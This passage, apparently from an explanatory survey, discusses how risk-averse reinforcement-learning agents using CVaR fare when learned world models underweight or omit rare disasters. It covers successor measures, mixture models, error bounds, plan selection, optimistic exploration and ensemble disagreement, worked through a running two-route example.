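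Kastner and colleagues list two open problems. They have no bound on the error for risk measures that the chosen statistics don't determine, such as CVaR when the statistics are two moments. They also don't know how much it matters that they match the statistics only for a random sample of policies, when the theory requires a match for every policy.

### Learning where a policy goes before knowing the reward

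A model trained on return statistics is tied to one reward function. If the user later decides that a late delivery is worse than a scratched van, the agent must relearn the statistics and the model. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that keeps the information about risk without depending on the reward.

They start from the *successor measure*, which gives the expected share of time that a policy spends in each part of the state space, with later time counting for less. The average reward over this measure, divided by $1-\gamma$, is the expected return. The successor measure therefore determines the mean return for any reward function, but not the spread of returns.

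The *distributional successor measure* keeps each possible future separate. If a trajectory visits the states $X_0,X_1,\dots$, its own share of time in a region $S$ is

$$M(S)=\sum_{k}(1-\gamma)\gamma^k\,\mathbf 1\{X_k\in S\}.$$

This share is random because the trajectory is random, and the distributional successor measure is the distribution of $M$. For the fast route, it assigns probability 0.98 to the pattern of visits in a safe trip and 0.02 to the pattern in a disaster. Given a reward for each state, each pattern yields one return, and the two returns with their probabilities form the whole return distribution. The reward has to be a fixed function of the state, because random rewards would add variation that the visits don't determine.

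Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the measure with a *δ-model*, a set of equally weighted generative networks that each represent one pattern of visits. They train it by bootstrapping, much as a distributional critic learns returns. Equal weights cause the same problem as too few quantiles in a quantile head, because 20 networks can't give a disaster a probability of 0.02.

The method needs no long rollouts, so one-step errors don't build up along a simulated path. In the pendulum task, Wiltzer and colleagues predicted return distributions for reward functions they hadn't used in training, and compared the predictions with real episodes. The δ-model was more accurate than all the alternatives, including rollouts in a learned one-step model. The rollouts accumulated so much error that their predictions were less accurate than a single point at the true mean, which has no spread.

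The δ-model also correctly ranked two policies in a windy grid world under each of two new reward functions, both by the mean and by CVaR at $\alpha=0.4$. Under one of the reward functions, one policy had the better mean and the other had the better CVaR, so a successor measure that only gives the mean would have got the CVaR ranking wrong.

However, Wiltzer and colleagues only evaluated and ranked given policies. The measure describes where one policy goes, so an agent has to keep updating it as its policy improves. They didn't test whether an agent can find a policy with a good CVaR this way. Their tail level of 0.4 is also too mild to show how well the method captures rare disasters.

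### Keeping maximum likelihood and changing the model

*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) keeps the maximum-likelihood loss but uses a model that can predict several distinct futures. The model has no information about the reward or the risk measure, and the goal is for its predictions to be accurate enough to use with any reward or risk measure.

The system belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures, which predict a compact representation of the future instead of raw images. The simplest versions predict a single representation, so if an obstacle can be passed on the left or the right, they may predict a path through the middle. Huang's network instead outputs a weighted mixture of $K$ normal distributions:

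$$p(z'\mid z,u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(z,u)\,\mathcal N\big(z';\mu_k(z,u),\Sigma_k(z,u)\big),$$

where $z$ is the current representation, $z'$ the future one and $u$ the planned actions. The weight $\pi_k$ is the probability of future $k$, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. A mixture could represent the fast route with one narrow component near 100 and another near 0, which is exactly what the single normal distributions in 1R2R cannot do.

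The model samples one component per trajectory and keeps it throughout, which matters a great deal for tail risk. Suppose a fault has probability 0.5 and, if it occurs, reduces the return by 10 points at each of 12 steps. The average return over the worst half of episodes is then $-120$. If the model sampled fault or no fault afresh at every step, most simulated episodes would contain about six faulty steps, and the average over the worst half would be only about $-74$. In a simulated video task with three possible futures, Huang found that 99.6% of sampled trajectories switched from one future to another when the component was sampled afresh at each step, and none did when it was sampled once per trajectory.

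Huang tested planning with a simulated robot that has to get past an obstacle in 12 steps. The robot chooses its actions, but hidden randomness determines whether it passes above or below. The first three rows of the table use the same trained mixture model and differ only in how the planner scores the model's predictions. The results are averages over five runs.

| Planner | Collisions | Path length |
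|---|---|---|
| Cost of the mean trajectory | 55.6% | 1.20 |
| Mean cost over the mixture | 0.25% | 1.16 |
| CVaR of the cost over the mixture | 0.16% | 1.17 |
| Mean cost, single normal distribution | 0% | 1.45 |
| Mean cost, separate paths with no spread around them | 6.0% | 1.16 |
| Mean cost, true simulator | 0.18% | 1.16 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from scoring every predicted future instead of scoring their average. Switching from the mean cost to CVaR made little further difference, which isn't surprising because the mean cost already discourages collisions strongly. The reported costs imply that a collision has a cost of about 8, compared with about 1.2 for an ordinary path.

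The single normal distribution made the robot too cautious. It spread across both paths and put probability on the obstacle between them, so the planner chose a detour about 25% longer than necessary. A normal distribution can also underestimate the risk of rare, extreme disasters, but this task has none.

Huang's planner also worked with a few known coordinates, so the test doesn't cover the difficulty of learning a representation from images. If a representation omits a warning sign, the model can't predict the danger, however many components its mixture has. Training could also make the model miss rare disasters, because Huang adds a small penalty when a component accounts for too little of the data, to stop components from going unused. A component that represents a one-in-ten-thousand disaster should account for very little of the data, so the penalty would push it towards ordinary outcomes.

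## What happens when the model gives disasters too little probability

A tail objective can compensate for a model that underestimates the probability of a disaster, but only to an extent that depends on $\alpha$, and it can't compensate for a model that leaves the disaster out. The choice between the two routes shows both points.

The fast route returns 100 with probability 0.98 and 0 with probability 0.02, and the safe route always returns 85. If the model gives the disaster a probability $\hat p$ of at most $\alpha$, the fast route's CVaR in the model is

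$$100\left(1-\frac{\hat p}{\alpha}\right).$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, the fast route's CVaR is 80 with the correct $\hat p$ and 90 with half that value, so with the halved estimate the agent wrongly takes the fast route. The choice flips at $\hat p=0.015$, a quarter below the correct value, so smaller underestimates don't change the route.

Here is the fast route's CVaR under the true probability and under two wrong models:

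| Tail level $\alpha$ | True hazard, 0.02 | Model with 0.01 | Model with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

### Compensating with a lower tail level

With the hazard at half its true probability, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.05 brings the rating back to 80, and the agent takes the safe route again. The same rule called for $\alpha=0.01$ against a tenfold error earlier, and it works for any return distribution. Suppose no outcome is more than $k$ times as likely in the world as in the model. Probabilities that the risk envelope allows in the world are then at most $k/\alpha$ times the model's, so the envelope at level $\alpha/k$ allows them in the model too. Therefore

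$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha/k}(\text{model})\le\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\text{world}).$$

The value of $k$ is unknown, though, and differs from one part of the model to another. Suppose the model correctly gives a second fast route a hazard of 0.01. The route's true CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 90, so an agent meant to maximize its average return over the worst tenth of trips should take it. At $\alpha=0.05$ the route's CVaR is only 80, so the agent takes the safe route, which lowers its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ by 5 points and its average return by 14. The model gives both fast routes a hazard of 0.01, so no single $\alpha$ produces the right choice for both.

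If the model gives a hazard zero probability, no $k$ is large enough, as the last column of the table shows. A tiny positive probability is hardly better. If $\hat p$ is one in a million, the agent takes the safe route only when $\alpha$ is below $\hat p/0.15$, or about one in 150,000. It would need millions of rollouts to find the disaster, and would then avoid every route with a comparable risk in the model.

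A better learning algorithm does not solve this. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a paper on world models written as computer code, states that $N$ independent samples all miss a rule that applies in a fraction $r$ of cases with probability $(1-r)^N$. When they all miss it, no learner can infer the rule from the sample. For the fast route, records without a disaster could equally well come from a world where the route is safe, so an agent that sees only those records has to behave the same way in that world as in the dangerous one. Taking the fast route loses 5 points of CVaR in the dangerous world, and avoiding it loses 15 points in the safe one. Only knowledge from outside the records, such as the fact that roads sometimes collapse, can favour one choice over the other.

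### How large the error can get

The general bound uses the *Wasserstein distance* $W_1$ between two return distributions. This is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving a probability $p$ by a distance $d$ takes $pd$ work. Turning the correct model's distribution into that of the model with half the hazard requires moving 0.01 of probability by 100 points, so $W_1=1$. Equivalently, $W_1$ is the average gap between the quantiles of the two distributions.

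CVaR is also an average of quantiles, taken over the lowest fraction $\alpha$. For return distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Q)\big|\le\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\big|\mathrm{VaR}_u(P)-\mathrm{VaR}_u(Q)\big|\,du\le\frac{W_1(P,Q)}{\alpha}.$$

The second step extends the integral from the tail to all quantiles, which can only increase it. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) proves the same bound from the threshold form of CVaR, and Trinh and colleagues use the quantile proof given here.

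For the fast route at $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is 10, which equals the gap between 90 and 80. The bound is exact whenever the whole error lies in the tail, as it does when the model underweights a disaster. The gap grows to 50 at $\alpha=0.02$, then disappears at 0.01, where true and modelled CVaR are both 0. Lowering $\alpha$ can therefore make the rating less accurate while improving the choice. The bound limits the error in the rating, but the choice depends on whether the rating is above or below 85.

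Subtracting $W_1/\alpha$ from the model's CVaR turns the bound into a safety margin. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) bounds the tail cost under a shifted distribution in this way, as the cost in the model plus a Wasserstein margin. But someone has to supply the distance, which can't be estimated from records without disasters. A margin that is the same for every plan also leaves the ranking unchanged. With a margin of 20, the fast route scores 80 and the safe route 65 in a model without the disaster, so the fast route still ranks first. To change the choice, the margin has to be larger for plans about which the agent has less data. An ensemble tries to estimate such a margin.

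A small error in probability is only harmless if the possible losses are limited. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) assumes instead that the $p$th power of the loss has an average of at most $M_p$. It gives a case where moving a probability $\varepsilon$ changes CVaR by exactly

$$\frac1\alpha\,M_p^{1/p}\,\varepsilon^{1-1/p}.$$

With $p=2$, a root-mean-square loss of 100 and $\alpha=0.1$, an event with a probability of one in ten thousand and a loss of 10,000 can change CVaR by $100\times0.01/0.1=10$ points. Leaving that event out of the model distorts the rating as much as halving the hazard on the fast route.

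These results compare whole return distributions, whereas a learned model makes its errors one transition at a time. Ni and Lai connect the two with what they call a simulation lemma. If returns lie within a range of width $2B$, a fixed policy's CVaR in two models $T$ and $\widehat T$ differs by at most

$$\frac{2B}{\alpha}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(T_h,\widehat T_h\big)\big],$$

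where $h$ numbers the steps and TV is the total variation distance between the two predictions for the next state. The fast route has a range of 100 and a single error of 0.01, which again gives 10. An episode of 50 steps with an average error of only 0.001 per step could be out by 50 points.

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits, whereas training minimises an average over those in the data. A model can therefore have a tiny average error on its training data and a large one along the path the agent chooses.

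Ni and Lai also show that the factor $1/\alpha$ cannot be reduced. Suppose a return is 0 with probability $p\le\alpha$ and 1 otherwise, so that its CVaR is $1-p/\alpha$. Lowering the probability of the bad outcome by $\varepsilon$ then raises CVaR by exactly $\varepsilon/\alpha$. The fast route has this form when its returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### More rollouts of the wrong model

Simulating more rollouts reduces the sampling error but not the model's error. Han and Zhu (2026) explain this difference unusually clearly in *RCSP*, which presents a planner for mobile robots that move among other moving objects. The planner considers several simple hypotheses about each obstacle, for example that it will stand still, give way or move aggressively. It weights them by how well they predicted recent observations, then samples futures from the weighted mixture. It scores each candidate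 velocity by its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of its risk, and a separate safety filter checks the chosen command before the robot carries it out.

Suppose risks lie between 0 and $B_G$, and the planner compares $m$ commands on $N$ sampled futures. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every command's sampled CVaR is within

$$\frac{B_G}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2N}}$$

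of its CVaR in the model. For the two routes with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 15 points with 10,000 rollouts and 1.5 with a million. If the model has half the hazard, a million rollouts give the fast route a score very close to 90. Han and Zhu state that their guarantee does not imply that the chosen command is safe in the true environment.

The planner has some protection against missing hazards because it never lets a hypothesis's weight fall to zero, so it still treats an aggressive obstacle as possible after a long run of calm ones. This helps only with behaviour that is on its list of hypotheses. In some of the experiments with a longer list, the planner may sample only from the hypotheses with the highest weights, which could exclude the rare ones that the minimum weight was meant to keep.

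The safety filter seems to have mattered more than the tail objective. The filter uses the obstacles' current positions and speeds, not the sampled futures. In 60 simulated runs through narrow passages, RCSP always reached the goal without a collision. A version that scored the mean risk but kept the filter had one collision. A version with CVaR but no filter collided in 47% of runs. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark that Han and Zhu did not design around their method, RCSP succeeded in 80% of runs, while two established planners, DWA and TEB, succeeded in 97% and 93%.

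### Why training leaves the error in place

If the data contains the hazard at its true rate, maximum likelihood should in principle find that rate. But it has very little incentive to do so. When the true probability is $p$ and the model has $\hat p$, the average training loss rises by

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}.$$

In the example with the car colours, a model that gives the hazard a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.02 has an expected log loss 0.004 nats higher per trip, where a nat is the unit of log-probability in natural logarithms. For a hazard with a small true probability $p$, halving the predicted probability from $p$ to $p/2$ raises the expected log loss by about $(\ln 2-\tfrac12)\,p$, or $0.19p$. If the true probability is one in ten thousand, the increase is 0.00002 nats.

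Held-out data would not reliably expose the error either. A thousand test trips contain 20 disasters on average, and the model with half the hazard fits them better than the correct model if there are 14 or fewer, which happens about one time in ten. This assumes that the two models are otherwise identical. In practice, a gain of 0.004 nats per trip anywhere else in the prediction would hide the difference. On average, the evidence favours the correct model by 20 to 1 only after about 15 disasters, which takes about 770 trips at this hazard and about 155,000 if the hazard is one in ten thousand.

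Larger errors increase the loss more. Reducing the predicted hazard from 0.02 to one in a million adds 0.18 nats, about 46 times as much as halving it, and predicting exactly zero makes the loss infinite as soon as one disaster appears in the data. Likelihood training therefore gives reasonable protection against dropping a hazard that appears often in the data, if the network can represent it, but much less against moderately underestimating one. For a hazard of one in ten thousand, even a hundredfold underestimate adds only 0.0004 nats.

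Some common tests of generative models hide the problem. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that best-of-many scoring, which gives a model credit if any of its samples matches the real outcome, conceals misplaced probability. If a test draws 300 futures for the fast route, the samples will include a disaster 95% of the time with the model that halves the hazard and 99.8% of the time with the correct model, so both would look excellent.

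The same work distinguishes producing a rare event from estimating its probability. A video generator can show a pedestrian stepping in front of a car when a user asks for it, but the clip doesn't indicate how often pedestrians do this. Adding such clips to the training data can introduce a hazard that was missing, but the designer chooses how often it appears. If generated disasters make up a tenth of the fast-route data, the model learns $\hat p=0.1$, and the route's CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ falls to 0. The agent would then refuse any route given the same share of generated disasters, however safe the real route is.

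### Choosing among lucky plans

So far the model has contained one error about one route. A planner compares many plans, and it tends to choose those that the model's errors make look better than they are.

Suppose the agent has 100 fast plans, each with a true hazard of 0.02, and the data contains 50 tries of each. The chance that a plan shows no failure is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, so about 36 of the plans have no recorded failures. A model that estimates each hazard by counting failures gives these plans a CVaR of 100 at $\alpha=0.1$, and the agent chooses one of them. That plan's true CVaR is 80, while the safe route's is 85. The risk-averse agent ends up making the same choice as an agent that maximises the mean, but it overrates the plan by 20 points rather than 2.

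This mistake would happen 36% of the time with a single plan. The chance that at least one plan has a perfect record rises to 90% with five plans and nearly 100% with a hundred. So a model can be right on average over all plans and still be badly wrong about the chosen one.

The records are still useful. If half of the plans had a hazard of 0.001 instead, about 66 plans would have a perfect record, and 48 of these would be the safer kind, so a random pick from the 66 would be safer than a random pick from all 100. The advantage disappears if the dangerous plans are slightly faster, because the agent then prefers them among the plans with perfect records.

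*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes this effect in games whose rules a language model has written as code. A common check plays random games and compares the code's predictions with the real outcomes. Code that lacks a rare rule can pass, because random play seldom triggers the rule. A planner that uses the code then steers towards the situations where the missing rule applies. The paper quantifies the danger as the loss from playing with the wrong rules, multiplied by the probability $(1-r)^N$ that the check misses the rule.

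The frequency of a disaster in the data is therefore no guide to its frequency in use. Suppose the fast route ends in disaster once in 50 trips, and only 50 of the 5,000 recorded trips took it. The data then contain about one disaster in 5,000 trips, but once the planner chooses the fast route, the rate is one in 50. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of world-model safety, makes the general point that the planner's search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter.

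A learned model can also miss a hazard that appears in its data. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* reports that the language models in the earlier game experiments could translate a description of the rules into code, but did not infer the unstated rare rule even when the sample contained it.

### Driving models that rarely imagine a crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests current driving models for this problem. It uses 100 recorded scenes in which the car collides with something. The model receives the observation before the collision and the path the car actually took, but nothing about how other road users will move. The test measures the share of the model's imagined futures that contain a collision.

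Existing models rarely predicted a crash. In some predicted futures, the car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping before the conflict. When a planner uses such a model to test what happens if the car keeps going, the model predicts what happens if it brakes. The dangerous path and a cautious one then both end safely in the model's predictions, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

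The low share of predicted collisions does not by itself prove that the model underestimates their probability. The test includes these scenes because they ended in a collision, and even a perfect model would predict other outcomes if the other driver could still have stopped. But leaving the given path is an error at any collision probability, and it is worse for a tail objective than an ordinary underestimate. CVaR can give more weight to the few predicted collisions, but if the model replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the worst tenth of its predicted futures describes the wrong action.

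Most recorded drives are by people who avoided a collision, so a model that imitates them learns that cars about to collide usually brake. This biases its predictions toward safe outcomes when an agent uses it to predict what would happen without braking.

### Letting the agent find out by experience

An agent that learns online can correct this kind of error. If it wrongly believes that a plan is safe, it will use the plan, see the disasters and update its model. Experience corrects errors in a plan's favour fastest, because they make the agent try the plan.

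When one of the 36 plans with perfect records fails for the first time, its rating drops below 100, and the agent moves on to another plan that still has a perfect record. The agent won't consider the safe route until all 36 have failed at least once, which takes at least 36 real disasters over about 1,800 trips. The true number of disasters is higher, because many of the plans will still have a rating above 85 after one failure. An agent that recognises what the plans have in common could learn much faster, but a table of separate estimates can't do this.

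The agent can also be unlucky with a good plan and abandon it too soon. Systematic exploration algorithms avoid this through *optimism*, rating every plan as highly as the data plausibly allows. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) applies optimism to CVaR. Its algorithm learns a categorical return distribution, like C51. Before using the distribution, it moves a probability of $c/\sqrt n$ from the lowest returns to the highest possible one, where $n$ is the number of tries so far and $c$ is a constant the user chooses.

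The amount that it moves comes out of the tail, so the agent starts by deleting the hazard from its own estimate. With the true hazard of 0.02 and a maximum return of 100, the optimistic CVaR of the fast route at $\alpha=0.1$ is about

$$80+\frac{1000\,c}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $c=0.5$, this stays above 85 until $n=10{,}000$. An agent that already knew the safe route's return would make 10,000 trips on the fast route, with about 200 disasters, before switching to the safe one. A smaller $c$ shortens this period but weakens the guarantee of optimism.

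Keramati and colleagues prove that the optimistic estimates converge and that, with a large enough $c$, they are with high probability at least as high as the true CVaR. The proof covers evaluating a given policy in a tabular MDP. It doesn't bound how long the agent takes to find a good policy.

They tested the method on a machine-replacement problem and on simulators of HIV treatment and type 1 diabetes, with $\alpha=0.25$ in the results they report. It learned faster than the alternative of acting at random in a small share of steps. In the diabetes simulator, they also counted the learning episodes in which the patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low:

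| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimism roughly halved the number of severe episodes, because the agent reached a good policy sooner. Even at the lower rates, one in every 24 to 71 learning episodes would be severe if the patients were real. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

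Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, provide the missing bound on learning time. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, adds the remaining threshold to the state, as Bäuerle and Ott do. In each episode it

1. estimates transition probabilities by counting;
2. works backwards to find the smallest expected shortfall for every threshold, subtracting a bonus that shrinks as the count for a state and action grows;
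3. picks the threshold and policy with the best optimistic CVaR;
4. runs that policy for one episode and adds the results to the counts.

For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, with returns between 0 and 1, the regret in static CVaR grows no faster than

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAK}}{\alpha},$$

up to logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as $K$ grows. An earlier bound by Bastani and colleagues was larger by a factor of $S\sqrt H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. If the returns of every policy also have a continuous distribution whose density never falls below some positive minimum, the bound improves to $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$, which matches the best that any algorithm can achieve in the worst case. The fast route does not meet this condition, because it returns either 0 or 100 and nothing in between. Most disasters that differ in kind from ordinary bad luck leave a similar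 gap.

Both bounds assume that states and actions fit in a table and that the agent knows the reward distributions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 states, 5 actions and $\alpha=0.1$, bringing the average shortfall down to 5% of the return range takes on the order of 20 million episodes under the first bound and 2 million under the second. These are worst-case figures, and most problems should take fewer episodes.

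Any agent needs a minimum number of tries to compare rare risks. Wang and colleagues prove their lower bound with two options whose failure rates are $\alpha$ and $\alpha-\varepsilon$. Their CVaRs differ by $g=\varepsilon/\alpha$, but each try provides only about $\varepsilon^2/\alpha$ nats of evidence, so telling them apart takes on the order of $1/(\alpha g^2)$ tries. For a gap of 5% of the return range, that is 4,000 tries at $\alpha=0.1$ and 40,000 at $\alpha=0.01$. About 400 of the tries fail in both cases, so a rarer hazard takes more tries to measure but about the same number of disasters.

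Wang and colleagues describe low regret as a guarantee of safe exploration. It does guarantee that the total shortfall in CVaR stays under a known limit, but it does not limit the number of disasters and allows a great many early on. That may be acceptable for a trading agent with small positions or a robot that costs little to repair. *RACER* (2024), which trains a real vehicle to drive fast over rough ground, reports total crashes and rollovers during training along with the final speed. It aims to reduce failures rather than eliminate them, which it calls exceedingly difficult when learning from scratch.

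If the disaster would destroy the vehicle or kill someone, the agent cannot be left to correct its model through experience. It can learn the missing tail of the return distribution only by going through the disaster, or by practising in a simulator to which someone has already added the hazard.

### An experiment with thinned hazards

The derivations predict when a tail objective should stop working. One could test this directly by gradually removing a known hazard from the training data and measuring the true CVaR of the resulting policies.

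In Pérez Mendoza and Godin's option-trading task, training on more simulated price paths did not systematically improve the ordinary CVaR policy or the one with the fitted tail. But every training set came from the same simulator, so price jumps were equally common in each. At the simulated rate of jumps, even the smallest set contained more than a thousand paths with a jump. The result shows that these policies had enough data, but the comparison did not test what happens when jumps are rarer in training than in the test.

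A decisive version of the experiment could start from a large dataset and a simulator with a hazard of known probability. The experimenter would make six copies of the dataset, keeping 100%, 75%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 0% of the disaster records, and replace the deleted records with ordinary ones to keep the copies the same size. They would then train each method separately on each copy and evaluate the policies in the true simulator at a fixed tail level. On the two routes, 10,000 test episodes would measure CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ with a standard error of at most 1.4 points.

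For an agent that only reweights the model's probabilities, the two-route example gives exact predictions. It should keep taking the safe route as long as the data retains more than a fraction $7.5\alpha$ of the disasters:

| Tail level used in planning | Disaster records that must remain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 37.5% |
| 0.02 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 7.5% |

A neural network might do better than this if it can generalise from near misses, such as a road that was icy but passable. Testing this requires a second set of copies without the near misses. The experiment should also compare the model's error on the agent's chosen plan with its average error over all plans, because the difference measures the selection effect.

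The most important control is a twin world without the hazard. Once all disasters and near misses are removed from the data, the two worlds' datasets are the same, so any method that still avoids the fast route in the dangerous world will also avoid it in the twin. Results from the dangerous world alone would make this general caution look like knowledge of the hazard.

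## Whether disagreement between models can stand in for missing hazards

A tail objective can't account for a hazard that the model leaves out, so the agent needs another source of warning. Disagreement within an ensemble might provide one, because it marks an action as unfamiliar even if none of the models predicts a disaster. But disagreement shows where outcomes are hard to predict, which need not be where they are harmful. Models fitted to the same hazard-free data can also agree on a wrong prediction.

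### The case for disagreement as a warning

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure. If $M$ models make the predictions $\hat f_m(s,a)$, with average $\mu(s,a)$, their disagreement is

$$u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\|^2.$$

Where $u$ is high, the agent can plan conservatively, shorten its rollouts or collect more data.

CVaR over the ensemble produces similar caution without a separate penalty. Suppose five models predict returns of 110, 105, 100, 95 and 40 for a route that few vehicles have taken. The mean is 90, so an agent that maximises the mean prefers this route to the safe one, which returns 85. At $\alpha=0.2$ the CVaR is 40, so a risk-averse agent stays on the safe route whether or not the other route is dangerous.

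*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses disagreement between models as a proxy for unseen hazards. In its introductory example, a simulated car has to avoid two regions, but the training images never show it entering one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into that region, it predicts that the car will jump to a safe place outside. Because the predicted state looks ordinary, the system has to check how well the models agree on the transition that led there.

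*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) defends the same approach, arguing that disagreement is a good indicator of model error if the networks have enough capacity. It assumes that the ensemble is an unbiased estimate of the real dynamics wherever disagreement is below a threshold. That assumption is false when a familiar action can lead to a failure that isn't in the data.

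### A familiar route with an unrecorded failure

Suppose the records contain 5,000 trips on a fast route. Traffic makes the return vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A bridge on the route collapses on average once in 10,000 trips. The records contain no collapse, which is more likely than not in 5,000 trips.

Each ensemble member trains on a random resample of the records. The members disagree about the mean return by only about $10/\sqrt{5000}=0.14$ points. If the records contain no collapse, the resamples don't either, so every model assigns a collapse zero probability and a tail measure over the ensemble does not reflect that risk.

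The models start to agree long before the data can rule out such a failure. After 400 trips their estimates differ by only half a point, but it takes about 30,000 trips without a collapse to be 95% confident that the collapse rate is below one in 10,000. Even one recorded collapse would add little disagreement, because a resample contains it once on average, give or take one, and that variation changes the estimated mean return by about 0.02 points.

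A larger or more varied ensemble would not help, because no learner can infer a hazard that every sample misses. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves a bound for an agent with $N$ samples of each of two actions. Both actions normally lead to the same next state, but one leads elsewhere with probability $p$, and the agent doesn't know which. The bound also covers randomized algorithms, so it applies to ensembles whose members differ because of random resampling and starting points.

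When $Np$ is at most $1/4$, the probabilities of favouring the wrong action in the two cases add up to at least $3/4$. With $p=0.001$ and 250 samples of each action, the agent therefore favours the wrong action at least 37.5% of the time in one of the cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Before many failures, the system passes through unfamiliar states. A falling pole leans further than it ever did in the data, and a block tower wobbles before it topples. If the agent replans at every step, disagreement between the models about those states may still help it avoid the failure. But a bridge can collapse under ordinary conditions without passing through unfamiliar states first, so the models would not disagree beforehand.

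### Collisions rise when a planner avoids disagreement

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tests the claim that disagreement between models marks unpredictable states rather than harmful ones. A simulated robot has to reach a goal in a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It receives 32 lidar distances, the direction of the goal and its own velocity, but not the obstacles' motion. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time.

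Wang trained four types of model on the same 200 episodes: a physics formula with a learned correction, a fully learned network, a recurrent state-space model (RSSM) of the kind used in Dreamer, and an ensemble of three copies of the first type. The planner was always the same. It rolled out 50 action sequences for ten steps and chose the one with the lowest cost. With no risk term in that cost, these were the results over 200 episodes per model:

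| Model | Prediction error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 0.72 | 12% |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | 38% |
| Physics with correction | 1.18 | 18% |
| Fully learned | 1.47 | 14% |

Wang concludes that more accurate models did not lead to better plans. The three single models had equivalent average rewards within a margin of 1 point. But reaching the goal earns 5 points and colliding loses 5, so their collision rates could still differ by about 10 percentage points.

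The main experiment kept the model and planner fixed and added a risk term $\mathcal R$ with weight $\lambda$, so that the cost of a plan $\tau$ was essentially

$$C(\tau)=\text{final distance to goal}+\lambda\,\mathcal R(\tau).$$

Wang compared four risk terms. The first was disagreement between predicted states along the plan. The second came from a small network that predicts collisions, which Wang trained on about 50,000 states and actions from earlier episodes, labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. The other two used the predicted time until an obstacle came too close, and the smallest lidar distance along the plan. Each setting ran on the same 200 starting layouts:

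| Weight $\lambda$ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement made the robot collide more often, while the collision predictor cut collisions by almost half. Wang's explanation is that the models disagreed most in open space, so the penalty pushed the robot into narrow gaps. Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, at −0.06, because the models could predict an obstacle's path once the robot had seen it.

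### How far the navigation result reaches

The collision predictor clearly outperforms the disagreement penalty, with a reported $p$-value below 0.0001 at $\lambda=5$. It is less certain that the penalty itself does harm. Wang reports no test of the rise from 26% to 34%, and if the two sets of episodes were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Using the same layouts for both could strengthen the evidence, depending on how many individual episodes changed outcome.

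This is a single-author workshop paper with one main task, and some of its numbers don't fit together. The 26% baseline matches none of the four models. The training set has about 57,000 transitions from 200 episodes, but episodes of at most 200 steps would give no more than 40,000. Oddly, the ensemble also collided twice as often as a single copy of the model it averages. A second task, a pendulum with hidden damping, tests whether prediction accuracy matters but doesn't test the risk terms.

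The lidar comparison also favors lidar more than it appears to. Wang describes the lidar distance as feedback from the world, but the planner has to predict it for each future position by measuring from the robot's position in the model's rollout to the obstacles as currently observed. A collision in this task is just a distance that is too small, so the lidar term gives the planner almost the definition of the hazard. Apart from the risk term, nothing in the planner's cost refers to collisions, so the disagreement penalty had to keep the robot away from obstacles on its own. Any detour it caused may also have kept the robot among the moving obstacles for longer.

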